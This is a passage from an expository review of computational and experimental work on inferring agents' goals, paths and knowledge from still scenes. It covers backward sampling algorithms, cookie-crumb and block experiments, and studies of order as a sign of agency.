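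The algorithm uses *Russian roulette* to decide when to stop tracing back. A fixed limit would exclude every longer past, and a trace with no limit might never end, so the algorithm stops with probability 1/d at each state, where d is roughly how far back the traces go on average. If d is 5, it stops with probability 0.2 and continues with probability 0.8, and each time it divides the weight by the probability of what it did. For example, a trace has a 10.2% chance of going back exactly three steps, and the divisions multiply the weight of such a trace by 9.8. The chance times the multiplier is one for every length, so the average isn't biased against long pasts even though they are rare among the samples.

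The algorithm also treats the state where the trace stops as the agent's starting point, and multiplies by the prior probability of starting there. This works well if the agent could have started almost anywhere, but badly if it could only have started at one of a few doors.

The corridor shows how inefficient this can be. Suppose visitors always walk directly to their goal, the goal is cell 9 and the camera shows cell 4. The only possible past runs back four cells to the door at 0. A trace has an 8.2% chance of continuing exactly four times and then stopping, so its weight is 1/0.082, or 12.2. Multiplying by the prior of ½ for that door and dividing by the walk's length of ten gives a score of 0.61. Every other trace scores zero, because it either stops where nobody could have started or runs out of earlier cells. The average is 0.082 × 0.61 = 0.05, which is correct. But only about one trace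 in twelve contributes to it, whereas rejection sampling could use one walk in two.

In an example from Chandra and colleagues, an agent is known to have set out from a red house somewhere in the city. A backward trace from the observed state will probably not stop at a red house, and a walk simulated from a random red house will probably not pass through the observed state. The same difficulty arises in graphics when a scene has many lamps hidden from the camera. *Bidirectional path tracing* deals with it by simulating some walks forward from possible starts and storing how many steps each took to reach every state on its way. When a backward trace reaches a stored state, the algorithm completes the past with one of the stored beginnings.

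The method weights the result by how often the stored walks visit the state where the trace joins them. In the corridor, about half of the stored walks to goal 9 cross cell 4, each after four steps, so the trace can join one immediately. The full walk has four cells before the observed one and five after it, ten in all, and the score is ½ × 1/10 = 0.05. Every trace now gives the right answer if the stored walks used the two doors about equally. Russian roulette also cuts stored walks short, and weights compensate for this. The drawback is that an unlucky set of stored walks affects all the traces that share it.

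### Planning on demand

All of these calculations require the probability of each step, which depends on how good the step is for an agent who wants g. A common way to work out how good a step is is *value iteration*, which computes the value of every state for every goal in advance. In a city, this would include streets far from any route the agent could plausibly have taken. Chandra and colleagues think people probably don't do this, since they make such judgments quickly in settings they have never seen before. They add that irrelevant states should not make a problem harder.

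Where the agent has a single goal state to reach, their algorithm instead uses A* (pronounced "A-star"), a standard method for finding the cheapest route. A* explores states in order of the cost of reaching them plus an estimate of the cost still to come. The probability of a step then depends on how much closer it brings the agent to the goal:

p(y → y′ | g) ∝ exp(β × (C(y) − C(y′)))

Here C(y) is the minimum cost of getting from y to g. On the neighbour's street, a step toward the goal lowers this cost by one and a step away raises it by one, so with a β of 1.1 she again steps toward the goal nine times in ten.

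The algorithm runs A* backwards, from the goal to the state whose cost it needs. Every search in one calculation starts from the same goal, so the algorithm can reuse earlier results. To find the cost from cell 4 to cell 9, the search passes through cells 8, 7, 6 and 5 and computes their costs as well. When the trace moves back to cell 3, the search only has to go one cell further. A search from the agent's position to the goal would have to start again each time the trace moved.

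### Accuracy with ten samples

A mistake in any of the weights could make the estimates wrong without any obvious sign. Chandra and colleagues therefore compared their program with rejection sampling on a 4-by-4 grid, with the agent starting anywhere along one edge and the goal in a far corner. With 25,000 samples each, the two methods' likelihoods were indistinguishable in every cell, whether or not the new program used the store of forward walks. This is good evidence that the code is right for simple movement, because the two programs share little.

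They then tested the method on three harder problems. The first was a 7-by-7 room with three gems as goals, based on the crumb rooms. The agent either entered by one of two doors or could have started anywhere. The second was an 8-by-8 maze of doors, keys and gems, modelled on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze. An agent standing next to the green key, for example, probably wants the blue gem and needs the key to get it. In the third, someone starts to spell a word with six lettered blocks, a fire alarm goes off, and the observer sees the blocks left on the table.

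Error here is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and correct probabilities of the goals. If the correct probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimate is 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is 0.1, because a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1. The table gives the average distance when each method uses ten samples per goal. Chandra and colleagues didn't have the exact probabilities, so they used two substitutes, one from 1,000 samples of their own method and one from 10,000 rejection samples.

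| Task | Rejection, judged by 1,000 backward samples | Backward tracing, judged by 1,000 backward samples | Rejection, judged by 10,000 rejection samples | Backward tracing, judged by 10,000 rejection samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two doors | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.071 | 0.034 |
| Grid, start anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 | 0.153 | 0.084 |
| Keys, holding none | 0.409 | 0.108 | 0.672 | 0.410 |
| Keys, holding the pink key | 0.388 | 0.157 | 0.456 | 0.382 |
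| Keys, holding the green key | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.463 | 0.312 |
| Blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 | no stable answer | no stable answer |

(The workshop paper gave distances twice as large for the three keys tasks, for both methods, and the same distances for the others. The later figures look like a correction for having left out the "half" in the formula.)

Backward tracing is more accurate on every task, whichever reference is used. On the grids, ten samples per goal misplace only 3 to 8% of the probability. The blocks estimate is much rougher, with a distance of 0.358. An estimate that far off could give the true word a probability of 64% when it should be certain. Rejection sampling is almost useless there because a simulated speller would have to pass through the exact arrangement on the table. For some of the pictures, even 1,000 simulated attempts produced no match.

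The results for the keys maze are harder to interpret. If both references were close to the truth, switching between them would hardly change the distances. Switching has little effect on the two-door grid, but when the agent holds no key, it raises the distance for backward tracing from 0.108 to 0.410. The two references must therefore differ by at least 0.30 on average, so one or both are far from the correct answer. Rejection sampling is more likely to be inaccurate, because few of its 10,000 walks will have matched an unusual position in the maze. The agreement on the 4-by-4 grid does not resolve this, because that grid had no keys or doors. The maze is small enough for an exact calculation by grouping walks, which would have been a better reference than either, but Chandra and colleagues do not report one.

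### How large is the saving?

Chandra and colleagues describe their algorithm as up to 30,000 times more efficient than earlier work. The figure comes from dividing the 300,000 or more paths per goal in the crumb model by the ten samples per goal in theirs. This ratio ignores how much computation each sample takes. A rejection sample is one simulated walk, while each of their samples needs a simulated future, a backward trace that weighs several earlier states at each step, and a share of the planning and the stored walks. They give no running times, so the reduction in computation could be considerably smaller.

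More seriously, the two sample counts do not give the same accuracy. Lopez-Brau and colleagues chose a large number of paths to get precise predictions, and nothing suggests that they needed so many to match the accuracy of ten backward samples. On the two-door grid, rejection sampling had an error of 0.063 with only ten samples. The error of a Monte Carlo average typically halves when the number of samples quadruples. By that rule, rejection sampling would need about 60 samples per goal to match backward tracing's error of 0.026 on that grid, and about 90 to match it when the agent could have started anywhere. With 300,000 samples, its error would be below 0.001. At equal accuracy, the reduction in samples in these rooms therefore looks closer to sixfold or ninefold than to 30,000-fold.

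The reduction in samples is larger in the problems for which Chandra and colleagues designed the method. In the blocks task, ten backward samples give a rough but usable estimate for pictures where 1,000 rejection samples can give none, so the advantage is more than a hundredfold. The rule about quadrupling does not help extend the comparison, because it does not apply while most batches contain no matching walk. Ten samples were also enough to produce inferences that resemble human ones, which bears on the separate question of whether people could be doing something similar.

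Nobody has proved how fast the estimates converge. The computation for one sample grows in proportion to the average depth of the traces and the number of goals, but Chandra and colleagues leave for future work how many samples a given problem needs. Unbiased estimates can still converge slowly. With d at 5, a trace goes back exactly 20 steps about once in 430 attempts, and the weight from stopping and continuing is then about 430. If the true past is that long, most sets of ten samples will miss it and an occasional set will greatly exaggerate it. Only the likelihood estimates are unbiased. The observer divides them by their total to get probabilities for the goals, and the ratio of two noisy estimates is not generally right on average. A larger d means long pasts are sampled more often, but each sample takes longer.

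### Long lists of goals and unknown mechanics

Backward tracing can handle very many possible starts, but it still has to score every goal separately. This is easy with three gems, but a person in a kitchen might have any of thousands of goals.

Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling the goals too, with a *Metropolis-Hastings* method. It proposes random moves between goals, always accepting a move to a better-scoring goal and sometimes accepting a move to a worse-scoring one, so that it visits each goal in proportion to its probability. The method wouldn't need exact scores, because unbiased estimates of the likelihoods are enough.

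*Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) already applied this kind of search to a simulated drone whose path the observer can see. The model of the drone contains a route planner that makes random choices. The program can run the planner but cannot calculate the probability of a given route, so it reruns the planner with different goals and compares the results with the observed motion. The inferred goal also depends on the surroundings. For example, a goal inside an enclosure becomes somewhat probable if the entrance at the bottom is blocked, because the drone's path then no longer looks like a detour.

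*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) shortens the list of possible goals by drawing them from cues in the scene. An observer who sees the block "i" placed on top of "n" and "k" may think of "pink". If the next move puts "t" on top of "p", the visible letters still fit "pink", but someone spelling that word would be unlikely to cover a letter they needed. After each move, the method draws new candidate words from these cues and uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the moves irrational. It extends Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Sequential Inverse Plan Search and relies on seeing the moves in order. An observer with only a photograph of the blocks could draw candidate words from the letters in the same way, but would have to score them with something like backward tracing.

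Tracing backwards also requires knowing which states could have led to the present one. On a grid these are the neighbouring cells, but in a physical system the calculation can be difficult or have no unique answer. Chandra and colleagues tried the method on a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The picture shows the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the task is to infer how fast each is moving. Rejection sampling cannot solve this because positions and speeds are continuous, so a simulated run has zero chance of passing through exactly the observed state.

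Chandra and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the physics in reverse, and scored 121 combinations of cart speed and pole speed. When the pole had almost fallen over, the method inferred that it was falling fast and that the cart was moving quickly to get back under it. When the pole was nearly upright, it inferred that the pole was not rotating. These inferences are sensible, but they chose fairly clear cases and did not collect human judgments for comparison. Approximating the reversed physics also introduces error that more samples will not remove.

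### Other ways to recover an origin

Inferring a moving agent's origin together with its destination is an older idea than this work. *Inferring Complex Agent Motions from Partial Trajectory Observations* (Southey, Loh and Wilkinson, 2007) addressed tracking a target from a limited number of sightings. Most tracking methods of the time assumed simple motion over short distances, which did not help determine where someone was ultimately going. Southey and colleagues let the user supply any model of movement on a network of places, including a route planner such as A*, and treated it as a black box. From the sightings, they inferred probabilities for the target's origin, current position and destination.

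They did this with *hidden semi-Markov models*. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, a system moves step by step through states that the observer cannot see directly, and produces observable clues. The "semi" version also lets the system stay in each state for a variable length of time, which suits a target that moves more slowly on some stretches than others. The model can update the probabilities of many routes together, much like grouping walks on a grid, so it does not rely on a random simulation happening to match the sightings.

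The number of possible routes makes the calculation difficult. A map of 1,000 places has 999,000 ordered pairs of origin and destination. To keep the calculation practical, Southey and colleagues used graph abstraction, which replaces a detailed network with a coarser one. Merging the places into 100 regions, for instance, would leave 9,900 pairs but give a vaguer answer. The researchers also extended the method to several targets that look alike, with a shortcut for deciding which sighting belongs to which target.

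Their observer normally has more than one sighting, and two sightings in a known order show which way the target is moving. Backward tracing works without that information. It also concentrates on pasts that are plausible for the given state, so it doesn't need to simplify the whole map first.

Most newer work on scaling up goal inference again assumes that the observer sees some behaviour. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of variables in an inverse planning model, which researchers usually make by hand. It proposes a model of the agent, then repeatedly runs the inference and adjusts the model. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) scores each possible goal by how well it explains the latest action and adds this to the goal's score from earlier actions. Both methods could make richer models of agents practical, but they still need observed actions.

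Two other projects start from a state that needs explaining. *MARPLE* (2024) poses the problem of deciding which of two agents more likely caused a given state of a household, and one of its methods uses simulation. The observer also sees both agents at successive moments, and so can use their directions of movement as evidence. *VeriScene* (2026) reconstructs crime scenes from witness statements, photographs and physical traces. It drafts an account of the events, checks it repeatedly for contradictions, and only then turns it into a video. Its aim is a single coherent account with evidence cited for each part, whereas a sampler produces many possible pasts, each with a weight. A court may well find one account easier to examine, but if the evidence leaves two different pasts possible, as the photograph of the visitor in the corridor did, a single reconstruction can show only one.

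## What adults infer from crumbs, keys and unfinished words

The methods described so far calculate what an ideal observer should conclude from a snapshot. To find out what people conclude, researchers show adults a still scene, ask what the agent did or wanted, and compare the answers with a model's. The most detailed tests are the cookie-crumb experiments of Lopez-Brau and colleagues. They set the model's parameters and registered its predictions before collecting any judgments, so they could not adjust the model to fit the answers.

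| Experiment | Participants | What they worked out | Correlation with the model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 40 | Door and goal, from one pile of crumbs | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96) |
| 1b | 160 | The same, given nine earlier visits | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.92) |
| 2 | 40 | The path, drawn square by square | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.91) |
| 3 | 40 | Whether one or two people had been there | 0.76 (0.43 to 0.91) |

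The figure for Experiment 2 compares the model's probabilities with the share of drawn paths that used each door and reached each goal.

### One pile of crumbs

In Experiment 1a, participants each saw 23 of the small rooms, some of which had walls. For each room, they set a slider for each goal, from "definitely no" to "definitely", and one for each door if the room had more than one. Lopez-Brau and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to add up to one and then averaged them across people.

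They designed the rooms to call for different degrees of certainty. In some, the crumbs should make one goal nearly certain. In others, the crumbs should rule out one goal and leave two open, favour one goal only moderately, or hardly help at all. Sixteen rooms paired each of these four patterns for the goal with each of the same four for the door, and another seven had a single door. People were unsure in the rooms where the model's predictions were uncertain, which is better evidence for the model than their agreement with it in the clear cases.

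In these rooms, neither picking the goal nearest the crumbs nor extending a straight line from the door through the crumbs reliably identifies the likeliest goal. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also trained a regression to predict people's goal judgments from the number of doors, the distance between the crumbs and each goal, and the average distance between the crumbs and the doors. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with those judgments, compared with 0.95 for the model's predictions.

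That regression is a weak baseline. To predict the answers for one room, it had only the other 22 rooms to learn from, and all it learned about each was which goal people had rated highest. A stronger baseline would use the possible routes but not their probabilities. It would list every pairing of a door with a goal, remove the pairings whose shortest routes all miss the crumbs, and treat the rest as equally likely.

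In the corridor example, this rule makes the two goals equally likely when the visitor is in cell 4, whereas the full calculation makes goal 2 more likely. Yet across all ten cells, the two methods' results for the two goals correlate at 0.89, because both assign all the probability to one goal in the same four cells. A high correlation therefore does not show that people give less weight to long paths, as the size principle requires. Lopez-Brau and colleagues do not compare their model with a version without the principle.

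The instructions also supplied several of the model's assumptions. Besides ruling out errands, they told participants that the agent was equally likely to use any of the doors. The experiment shows that people can reason well from those assumptions, but not that they would make the same assumptions in a real kitchen. Before submitting their judgments, participants also had to answer an attention-check question, such as which corner was farthest from Door 1. This may have encouraged them to think about routes.

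The goals were plain coloured squares. Lopez-Brau and colleagues point out that if the squares had been a desk, an exercise bike and a television, participants could have drawn on their knowledge of such objects and on stereotypes about the people who use them. Participants also only had to expect the agent to take a short route, without considering what it believed.

### Nine earlier visits

An observer often knows something about a person's habits. In Experiment 1b, red crosses marked which doors the same agent had used on nine earlier visits, or which goals it had pursued, and participants judged the tenth visit. The researchers chose rooms where the crumbs had left the answer at least partly open, so that the history could affect participants' judgments. For example, if the crumbs fit goals A and C equally well and rule out B, a record of six visits to A, two to B and one to C should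 make A about six times as likely as C.

People saw the same room, each with a randomly chosen history, so differences between their answers should reflect the history rather than the room. The model matched the judgments about equally well whether the crosses marked goals (0.91) or doors (0.90).

However, Lopez-Brau and colleagues report no figures for a model that uses only the crosses or only the crumbs. In half of the rooms, the crumbs had given little information about the door or goal that the crosses marked, so a participant could do well in those rooms by counting crosses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people take habits into account, but weaker evidence that they give them the right weight.

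### Drawing the path

If people infer the goal by reconstructing what the agent did, they should be able to show its route. In Experiment 2, 40 people viewed the same 23 rooms and clicked on the squares they thought the agent had walked through. The program accepted any path that began at a door, passed through the crumbs and ended at a goal. Most drawings resembled the model's reconstructions, although people drew roundabout routes more often than the model did.

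To measure the match, Lopez-Brau and colleagues compared their model with a random walker that never steps straight back to where it just was. For each drawn path, they divided its probability under their model by its probability under the random walker. The average ratio was about 17,000, and the lowest was about 7,900.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. A random walker with three directions to choose from at every step would take any particular nine-step path about once in 20,000 attempts, so almost any model in which people walk towards something would do much better. It would be more informative to compare the results with those of a second model in which people also walk efficiently but always choose, say, the door and the goal nearest the crumbs.

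The stronger result comes from comparing the drawings with the judgments in Experiment 1a. Lopez-Brau and colleagues calculated the proportion of paths in each room that started at each door and ended at each goal. These proportions correlated at 0.89 with the earlier participants' slider ratings, even though each person drew only one path per room, so uncertainty could appear only as differences between people.

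Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that people sampled at random from the possible pasts, with more likely pasts coming up more often, rather than all drawing the single most likely path. In the corridor photograph, goal 2 has a probability of 71%. If 40 people sampled, about 28 would draw a walk to goal 2 and about 12 a walk to goal 9, whereas all 40 would draw a walk to goal 2 if they each chose the most likely path.

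But firm opinions that differ from person to person would produce the same split. If 28 people always favoured the nearer goal and the other 12 always favoured the farther one, the proportions would match the model even though nobody was uncertain or reasoned as the model does. The averaged sliders in Experiment 1a have the same weakness, since 40 people who each rate goal 2 at 70% produce the same average as 28 who are sure of it and 12 who are sure it is wrong. Researchers could separate these possibilities by looking at each person's sliders or by asking each person to draw several paths for the same room.

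### One visitor or two

In Experiment 3, adults saw two piles of crumbs in each room and judged whether one person or two had been there. Two piles along one short route suggest a single visitor. If no sensible route from a door to a goal passes both piles, there were probably two visitors. The 15 rooms ranged from "definitely one" to "definitely two", with three rooms at each of five levels.

The correlation of 0.76 has a wide interval because it is based on only 15 rooms. A regression on distances did much worse, at 0.19, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from 0.12 to 1.17. The model probably predicts the judgments better than distances do, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

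People differed most from the model in rooms where one answer was probable but not certain. The typical error was about 23 points on a 100-point scale in those rooms, compared with about 14 in both the definite and the uncertain rooms. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare precisely how well one visitor or two would explain the scene. A general tendency to assume a single visitor would not explain the pattern, because it would have shifted answers most in the uncertain rooms.

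The participants may have distinguished only three cases, namely one visitor, two visitors and no way to tell. Their answers would then be close to the model's in the definite and uncertain rooms, and off by about 25 points where the right answer was 75%. The averages fit this explanation but don't establish it.

### Gems and keys

Chandra and colleagues collected judgments on three harder problems, with 200 participants for each. Participants read the instructions, watched a sample video of an agent doing the task, and had to pass a comprehension test before seeing any snapshots. The researchers excluded nobody from the analysis. They describe the correlations between their model and people's judgments as strong in all three problems.

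One of the problems was the 7-by-7 room with three gems. In their workshop paper, Chandra and colleagues treat the crumb experiments as having already tested the two-door version. The new judgments are for the version in which the agent could have started anywhere. In one scene, the agent stands near the blue gem, and both people and the model infer that it wants that gem.

This inference is natural, but it reveals little about how people make it. The size principle favours nearby goals, so a person who always chose the nearest gem would usually agree with the model without considering any paths.

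The maze of doors, keys and gems is more informative because its scenes require some planning. When the agent stands empty-handed next to the green key, people infer, as the model does, that it wants the blue gem. They have to work out which gem an agent would need the key for, because distance to the gems alone would not give that answer.

A key in the agent's hand is also evidence about the past. Every agent starts without a key, so an agent holding the pink key must already have fetched it. Chandra and colleagues tested a scene in which such an agent stands just above the green key. Participants concluded that it still wanted the red gem, and the model's inference matched theirs. An observer could instead have supposed that the agent was collecting both keys, which would have left its goal unclear.

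The researchers left out positions where an agent would have no reason to be, such as far from the doors with a key already in hand, because asking about these positions repeatedly confused participants about how the task worked. The model explains an agent in a senseless place as the result of a series of slips, whereas the participants apparently began to doubt that they had understood the situation. Leaving these positions out made the task clearer, but it also removed the scenes where people's judgments were most likely to differ from the model's.

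### A word cut short by a fire alarm

In the blocks study, participants saw what an interrupted speller had left on the table. They judged which word the person was spelling and which blocks the person had touched. The six letters, D, E, G, G, I and R, can spell either DIGGER or RIGGED.

In one scene the word is DIGGER, which becomes RIGGED if its first and last letters are swapped. Suppose words read from the top of the stack down, and the person has left a stack reading G, G, E, R, with I and D loose on the table. Two more moves would complete DIGGER. To spell RIGGED, the person would have to take the whole stack apart to put the D at the bottom. Only the bottom block of this stack distinguishes the two words, because both contain G, G, E in that order.

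Chandra and colleagues plot their comparison with people for judgments about which blocks the person had touched, so it tests inferences about the past more directly than inferences about the goal. Some of those inferences are easy. A stack that spells most of a word is unlikely to have formed by accident, so the person probably placed its blocks. A loose block is harder because the observer does not know how the blocks were arranged at the start. The person may never have touched it, or may have moved it out of the way.

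This is a controlled version of the unfinished homework that removes some of the difficulties a teacher faces. The speller knows how to spell, the available letters limit the possible words, and everyone knows why the work stopped.

What unfinished work reveals depends on why the person stopped. An alarm can go off at any point, so the moment of the snapshot is unrelated to the task, as the size principle assumes. A pupil whose last line is 3x = 12 may have stopped because the bell rang or because they did not know how to divide both sides by 3. In the second case, the stopping point is evidence about the pupil's knowledge, and treating it as random would ignore that evidence. The study shows that people can interpret interrupted work, but not how they interpret abandoned work.

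Unlike the crumb experiments, none of the three studies compares people's judgments with a simpler rule. One obvious rule for the blocks is that the person touched the stacked blocks and left the loose ones alone. This rule would fail if some blocks were stacked at the start, but it might account for many of the answers. The keys maze gives the best evidence of the three that people consider plans, because simple rules about nearness would often fail there.

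### Adding a photograph from before

A second snapshot can show how the scene looked before the agent acted. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, studied judgments of this kind using photographs of block structures. Their model, GenEA, searches for sequences of hand movements that would turn one arrangement into another. It gives the agent a body with two hands, allows for small errors in placing blocks, and simulates how the blocks fall. It assigns higher probability to plans that take less effort, measured by the kinetic energy of the movements.

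In one kind of trial, 60 participants saw the arrangement before and after and judged which of two first actions the agent had taken. One scene begins with a tilted black block and a yellow block. If the agent removes the yellow block, the black one drops upright into its final position. People thought it slightly more likely that the agent had picked up only the yellow block than that it had used two hands to pick up both. When the researchers tilted the black block further, so that it would not right itself, people strongly preferred the explanation that the agent had picked up both.

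The earlier photograph makes this inference possible. In the later one, the black block stands upright, and an observer who saw only that picture would have little reason to suspect that gravity had put it there. The pair shows both the starting and the finished arrangement, so GenEA does not have to infer how far along the agent was and therefore needs no size principle.

But the pair also reveals the goal, so the observer knows what the agent achieved and has to infer only how. This makes the task easier than the crumb or key problems, where people had to infer the past and the goal together.

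GenEA's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.88, but this figure combines trials that used before-and-after pairs with trials that showed a hand picking up a block. In the block trials, participants chose which of two final arrangements the agent was aiming for. Because these trials show an action, they belong with ordinary goal inference. We can't tell from the combined figure how well the model predicts judgments from before-and-after pairs alone.

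Shah and colleagues' second experiment was a cleaner test because it used only such pairs. They showed 22 rearrangements to another 60 people and asked whether the person moving the blocks had used one hand or two. Their answers had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's predictions. If one block could not stay up without another beside it, people inferred two hands, since someone had to put both in place at once. They also inferred two hands when two stacked blocks had changed places, although one hand could have done it more slowly. When the two methods were about equally convenient, they gave answers near the middle of the scale.

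That correlation is probably a little too high. In three of the 22 rearrangements only one block had moved, and the researchers excluded the 13 of 73 people who did not clearly answer "one hand" for these. They kept the three scenes in the comparison with the model, which also predicted one hand, so agreement on those scenes was almost guaranteed.

Shah and colleagues tested whether removing one component of their model worsened its fit, a comparison the crumb experiments lack. A version that planned the same kinds of movement but did not simulate how blocks fall matched people significantly less well in both experiments. This is fairly direct evidence that people take gravity into account when they infer what someone's hands did.

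The researchers also recorded how long people took to answer. People responded faster when the model considered one option much more probable than the other, with correlations of −0.54 in the first experiment and −0.59 in the second. The model predicted response times better than people's own ratings did. Unlike the averaged ratings, response times offer some evidence about how people reach their answers. But in the second experiment, the version of the model without gravity predicted response times just as well, so those times do not show that people were simulating falling blocks.

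## Inferring presence, knowledge and roles from a still scene

In the crumb, key and block experiments, participants knew from the instructions that someone had acted in the scene. Outside the laboratory, an observer often has to infer this first. A hiker who finds three stones stacked beside a trail must decide that a person stacked them before asking what they are for. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) divide the task into detecting that an agent was there, reconstructing what it did, and explaining why.

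Bayes' rule handles detection the same way it handles goals. The observer compares how probable the scene would be if a person had made it with how probable it would be if nature had. If one walker in a thousand stacks stones, and frost and falling rock stack three stones on one trail in a million, then a person is a thousand times better as an explanation, provided that people use the trail at all.

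### Order and small errors

People associate order with agents from an early age. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which 12-month-old infants saw a ball turn a messy pile of blocks into neat columns. The infants looked longer, which researchers take as a sign of surprise, when a plain ball had created the order, but not when the ball had eyes. Seven-month-olds showed no systematic difference.

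But perfect order can be evidence against a human cause. Someone cutting a grid of circles out of paper with scissors will leave them slightly uneven, so a flawless grid suggests a stencil or a machine. Lopez-Brau therefore proposed that the best sign of a human is order with small mistakes, and tested whether such mistakes attract attention. In two experiments with 200 people each, participants saw seven or nine towers of blocks for three quarters of a second and reported whether one was different from the rest. Some searches were for a slightly crooked tower among perfect ones, and others were for a perfect tower among crooked ones.

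People found the crooked tower more easily. In the first experiment, their sensitivity score, which is zero for pure guessing, was 2.94 for crooked towers and 2.29 for perfect ones. Lopez-Brau then showed other participants the same blocks pulled apart, so that they no longer looked like towers, and the advantage shrank from 0.65 to 0.27. Lopez-Brau concludes that people attend more to traces of human action than to irregularity alone.

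That conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage. Pulling the blocks apart made the whole task much harder, with scores of 1.16 and 0.90, but the crooked arrangement's proportional lead barely changed, at 28% with towers and 29% without. In the second experiment, the leads were 26% and 28%. An irregular thing may simply be easier to spot among regular ones, whoever made them. The participants also made no judgment about people. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner cite more direct evidence from a study in which people were more likely to think that overly perfect objects came from a factory than from someone's hands.

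### When gravity explains the order

Order is evidence of an agent only if nothing else is likely to have produced it. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, tested whether people take this into account, using sounds instead of pictures. They showed 60 adults a staircase that worked as a xylophone, with each step playing a different note. There were two versions of the staircase, one with the notes scrambled and one with them in order, so that a ball rolling down it would play a descending scale. A curtain then hid the staircase, five notes sounded, and participants judged whether a rolling ball or a cartoon character had come down the pipe at the top.

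Participants answered on a scale from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred). The table gives their average ratings.

| Sound behind the curtain | Staircase with notes in order | Staircase with notes scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Scrambled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

People attributed the same descending scale to Fred on one staircase and to the ball on the other. Philosophers call this explaining away. Once gravity accounts for the order, the order is no longer evidence for an agent. Order itself also didn't strengthen the inference to Fred. On the ordered staircase, a ball could produce neither the ascending scale nor the scrambled notes, and people attributed the scale to Fred no more strongly than the scrambled notes. If they had relied on a learned association between order and agents, they would have attributed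 the scale to him more strongly.

People were less confident that the ball had made the notes when scrambled notes matched a scrambled staircase than when a descending scale matched an ordered one. This result fits causal reasoning less well. Suppose Fred plays an ascending scale a quarter of the time, a descending scale a quarter of the time, and otherwise hits the five steps in random order. If the ball and Fred are equally likely beforehand, a descending scale on the ordered staircase makes the ball 80% probable, because Fred might well have played it too. Scrambled notes that match the scrambled staircase exactly should make the ball more than 99% probable, because Fred would play that sequence only once in 240 attempts.

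They may have forgotten the exact sequence, but the list of stimuli suggests another reason. If the notes are numbered from lowest to highest, a ball rolling down the scrambled staircase would play 5-2-4-3-1, but the test sound was 1-3-4-2-5, the same sequence backwards. If the list is right, the ball could not have made that sound, and the people who chose it reasoned only that a jumbled staircase makes a jumbled noise.

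Lopez-Brau studied the same kind of inference with still pictures. Each of 34 images showed up to three blocks on the floor of a cardboard box with a funnel in its top. The 160 participants judged how likely it was that a person had reached in and moved some of the blocks. A computer model simulated 10,000 drops through the funnel and measured how closely the simulated results resembled each picture. The measure allowed for some sideways difference in a block's position but almost none in height, so that a block on the floor would not count as a near match for a block resting on another.

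The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.86. People also used what they knew about the blocks and the box. For example, they found a stack directly under the funnel more natural when the blocks were heavy, presumably because heavy blocks bounce less. Such effects were small, so most of the correlation probably reflects where the blocks lay.

The model uses only physics, and a low probability under physics is not enough to show that a person was involved. If a dropped block bounces into a far corner one time in a hundred, but a person would put it there only one time in a thousand, the bounce is still the better explanation. Lopez-Brau notes that a model which also accounted for what a person would be likely and able to do might predict the judgments better.

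Being familiar with an agent's behaviour is also not enough to infer its presence from traces. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for different predators, but according to field research that Lopez-Brau cites, they fail to infer a python's presence from its tracks or a leopard's from a carcass in a tree, even after seeing the animal and its traces together.

### What open drawers reveal about a searcher

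Once an observer has decided that someone was there, they may be able to infer from the scene what that person knew. Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *The Signature of All Things*, gave 35 children aged four to six pictures of dressers with some of their drawers open. The children saw two dressers at a time and chose the one that matched a description of the person who had opened the drawers. The five descriptions were of someone who knew exactly where an object was, knew roughly where it was, had no idea where it was, didn't know at first but then remembered, or was only playing.

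The researchers compared the children's choices with a model that extends inverse planning to actions nobody saw. The model predicts how a person would sensibly search given what they know, and so which drawers they would leave open. The children's choices varied by degree, in a pattern quantitatively similar to the model's predictions.

For example, suppose a dresser has three rows of three drawers, a toy is equally likely to be in any of them, and the searcher leaves each drawer open and stops on finding the toy. A searcher who knows the drawer opens one, a searcher who knows only the row is equally likely to open one, two or three, and a searcher who knows nothing is equally likely to open any number from one to nine. If we see a single open drawer, and the three states of knowledge were equally likely beforehand, the searcher knew the exact drawer with probability 69%, knew only the row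 with probability 23%, and knew nothing with probability 8%. Exact knowledge is the most probable because a searcher who knew less could also have opened more drawers, which makes opening just one less likely. The size principle follows the same reasoning.

The positions of the open drawers are evidence too. Suppose the three drawers in the top row are open and the rest are shut. This pattern is 84 times more likely if the searcher knew the row than if they opened three drawers at random. But a searcher who didn't know the row might work methodically from the top left, and would then be exactly as likely to leave this scene as one who did. The open drawers can't distinguish these two searchers, so the observer needs some idea of how people search when they don't know where to look, just as the observer of the corridor needed some idea of where the doors were.

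The children's task was easier than the detective's in one respect, because the experimenters named a state of knowledge and the children only had to choose the scene that matched it. A child could do this by imagining how the search would go and picking the dresser that looked more like the result. The detective has to infer the state of knowledge from the scene, which also requires weighing how common each state is. The children's success shows that they understood how knowledge shapes a trace, which is the likelihood part of the inference. It is weaker evidence that they could combine that likelihood with a prior.

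### Evidence that ought to be there

A missing trace can be informative. For example, two cups stand upside down on a table, one full of rice and the other holding a few large stones. Anyone who lifts the rice cup and puts it back will probably spill some grains, but they could do the same with the cup of stones without leaving a trace. If somebody lifted one of the cups and the table is clean, they probably lifted the one with the stones.

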